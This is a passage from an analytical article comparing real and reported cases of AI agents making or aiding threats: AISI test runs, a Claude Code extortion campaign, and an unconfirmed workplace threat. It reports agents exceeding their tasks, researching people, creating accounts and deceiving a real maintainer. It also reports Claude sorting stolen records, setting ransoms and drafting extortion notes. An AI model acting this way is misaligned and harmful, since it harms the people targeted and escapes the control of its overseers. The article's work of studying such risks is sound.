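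The agent did identify someone who could grant its request and get its messages to that person, both of which the AI Village agents found hard. Open-source projects make this easier than most workplaces do, because they usually show who approves changes and accept messages from strangers. An agent facing the committee described earlier would still have to find out who had voted against it.

A blackmailer could also use fake identities, for instance to make it look as though several people held copies of the evidence. But a target who catches the agent inventing people will doubt its evidence and promises too.

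In Summit Bridge, Anthropic's researchers deliberately blocked the model's harmless options. Similarly, in a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. This probably encouraged the behaviour, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent acted the same way even with the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid contacting people, because it thought this unnecessary for models with safety training.

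AISI is uncertain whether Mythos 5 recognised that the people were real, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by Willison. AISI also says its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. If the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise, the case is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to someone, though the maintainer received the same messages either way.

AISI stresses that it tested the models under permissive conditions, in configurations the public cannot get. It cannot yet say how likely the behaviour would be in other settings. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI still considers the Mythos sequence the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently.

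The agents' activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. In those three days, an agent with real leverage would have had time to send a threat, wait for an answer and carry it out. AISI says it is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

### Extortion with Claude's help

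A person made the clearest real threats in which a model played a large part. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

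The criminal decided to make money by extortion and wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude. The file gave preferred methods of attack, priorities for choosing targets, and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude then searched widely for vulnerable systems, and the criminal chose which organisations to attack from the results. Claude helped break into their networks and extract the data.

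Claude's later work is closer to what a blackmailer has to do. Claude sorted thousands of individual records, including addresses, financial information and medical files, by how the criminal could make money from them. It also analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote notes, displayed on the victims' machines, that cited exact financial figures, employee numbers and the regulations that applied to each victim's industry.

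The threats were conditional. The criminal would expose victims' data unless they paid within 48 to 72 hours, and the penalties increased over time. Anthropic says in one place that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and in another that some exceeded $500,000. If all 17 organisations had received a demand within that range, the total would have been between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Anthropic doesn't say how many received one, or whether anybody paid.

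A victim had more reason to believe these notes than a recipient of mass sextortion has to believe a spammer. The notes contained figures that proved the sender had the data, and locking an account would not have removed the criminal's copy. Unlike gangs that don't know what is in the files they have stolen, this criminal could tell each victim what it stood to lose, which may have raised the victim's estimate of h.

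It could do much less to assure victims that paying would prevent the harm. Claude's plans included blackmailing the victim organisation, selling its data to other criminals and extorting the individuals named in the data. An organisation that suspects such plans will expect some harm even if it pays. Suppose exposure would cost it $2 million, and it estimates a 90 per cent chance of exposure if it refuses. If it estimates a 60 per cent chance after paying, it should pay at most $600,000. If it estimates an 85 per cent chance after paying, it should pay at most $100,000.

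The option to extort individuals is also the part of the campaign most like the blackmail of Kyle, because it would have used stolen records to threaten particular people. Anthropic says Claude proposed this option but does not report that anyone received such a threat.

OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Anthropic similarly says that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to word the demands. But the criminal initiated the operation, gave Claude a purpose and a false justification, had it prepare the notes, and could presumably have stopped at any time.

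Outsiders can't check the division of labour in detail because Anthropic published simulated documents instead of the originals. Anthropic also has reasons to present its model as capable and its security team as effective. But it was disclosing serious misuse of its own product, so it probably wouldn't want to exaggerate too much.

The campaign is therefore strong evidence that a model can do much of the work of extortion for a person, but it provides almost no evidence that a model would start extorting people unprompted. The victims had a human criminal to fear, so their reactions would not show whether they would have believed a threat from an AI acting alone.

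Anthropic could see activity across the campaign because the criminal relied on Claude. Once it found the accounts, it banned them, began building a detector for this kind of activity, and shared technical details with other organisations. Rathbun's operator would have been harder to catch this way because he or she spread the work over several providers.

### The story of the blackmailed employee

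In January 2026, Barmak Meftah, a partner at the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures, told the news site TechCrunch that a company's AI agent had threatened to send an employee's e-mails to the board. If this happened as he described it, it is much closer to Summit Bridge than any of the other three cases, because a working agent threatened a real person with private information and no criminal had told it to.

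Neither the employee, the company nor the agent's developer has publicly confirmed the story. Without the message or a record of what the agent did, outsiders can't tell whether it made a serious threat, produced an odd sentence that somebody interpreted as one, or followed a person's instructions. The story may also have changed in retelling. Anthropic had published Summit Bridge seven months earlier, and as people passed on an account of that test, it could easily have turned into a story about a real event. There is no evidence that this happened here, but the resemblance is a reason to ask for documents.

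Meftah also has a financial interest in the subject. He sits on the board of WitnessAI, according to its *About us* page. WitnessAI sells software for controlling how businesses use AI, including their agents, and companies that worry about blackmail by their own agents are more likely to buy it. A promotional profile on YesPress says that WitnessAI's founders started it within Ballistic Ventures in 2023, and that Ballistic and Google's venture arm led a $27.5 million funding round in 2024.

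The story could still be true. An investor in security companies is well placed to hear about incidents that victims want to keep quiet, and an employee with embarrassing e-mails has an obvious reason not to come forward. But the same secrecy would make an invented or exaggerated story hard to disprove. Until someone produces more evidence, the story can't support an estimate of how often agents make threats, or even the claim that an agent has made one in a workplace.

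Even if the threat were confirmed, it would still be unclear whether the employee gave in or reported the agent. The employee's response would be at least as useful as the agent's message for judging the threat's credibility.

### The cases compared

Of the four cases, only the extortion campaign includes a confirmed conditional threat. Meftah's story also includes one, if it is true. Rathbun published first and stated no condition, and AISI reports no conditional threats in its runs. The intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal don't belong in this comparison because those agents were not trying to make a person do anything.

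In the table, "supplied" means an operator, a criminal or the situation provided the ability, and "absent" means the public record shows no sign of it. The entries for Meftah's story describe what he claims, and several are unknown.

| Ability | Matplotlib, February 2026 | AISI tests, July 2026 | Extortion campaign, 2025 | Meftah's story, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Done by the agent, from public records | Done by the agent, which researched the maintainers | Done by the agent, with methods the criminal supplied | The agent had the e-mails; how it got them is unknown |
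| Recognising leverage | Done by the agent, but weak: a charge of hypocrisy | Absent | Done by the agent, for a purpose the criminal supplied | Done by the agent, if the story is true |
| Choosing the target | Supplied: Shambaugh had closed the request | Done by the agent | Partly supplied: the criminal set priorities and the agent searched | Unknown |
| Reaching the target | Done by the agent, through accounts the operator supplied | Done by the agent, through accounts it created | Done by the agent and the criminal, on the victims' machines | Unknown |
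| Being believed | Absent: there was no threat to believe | Absent: there was no threat, and the deception failed | Partly supplied: the agent wrote the proof into the notes, but a human stood behind the threat; no payments reported | Unknown |
| Conditional threat | No | None reported | Yes | Yes, but unconfirmed |
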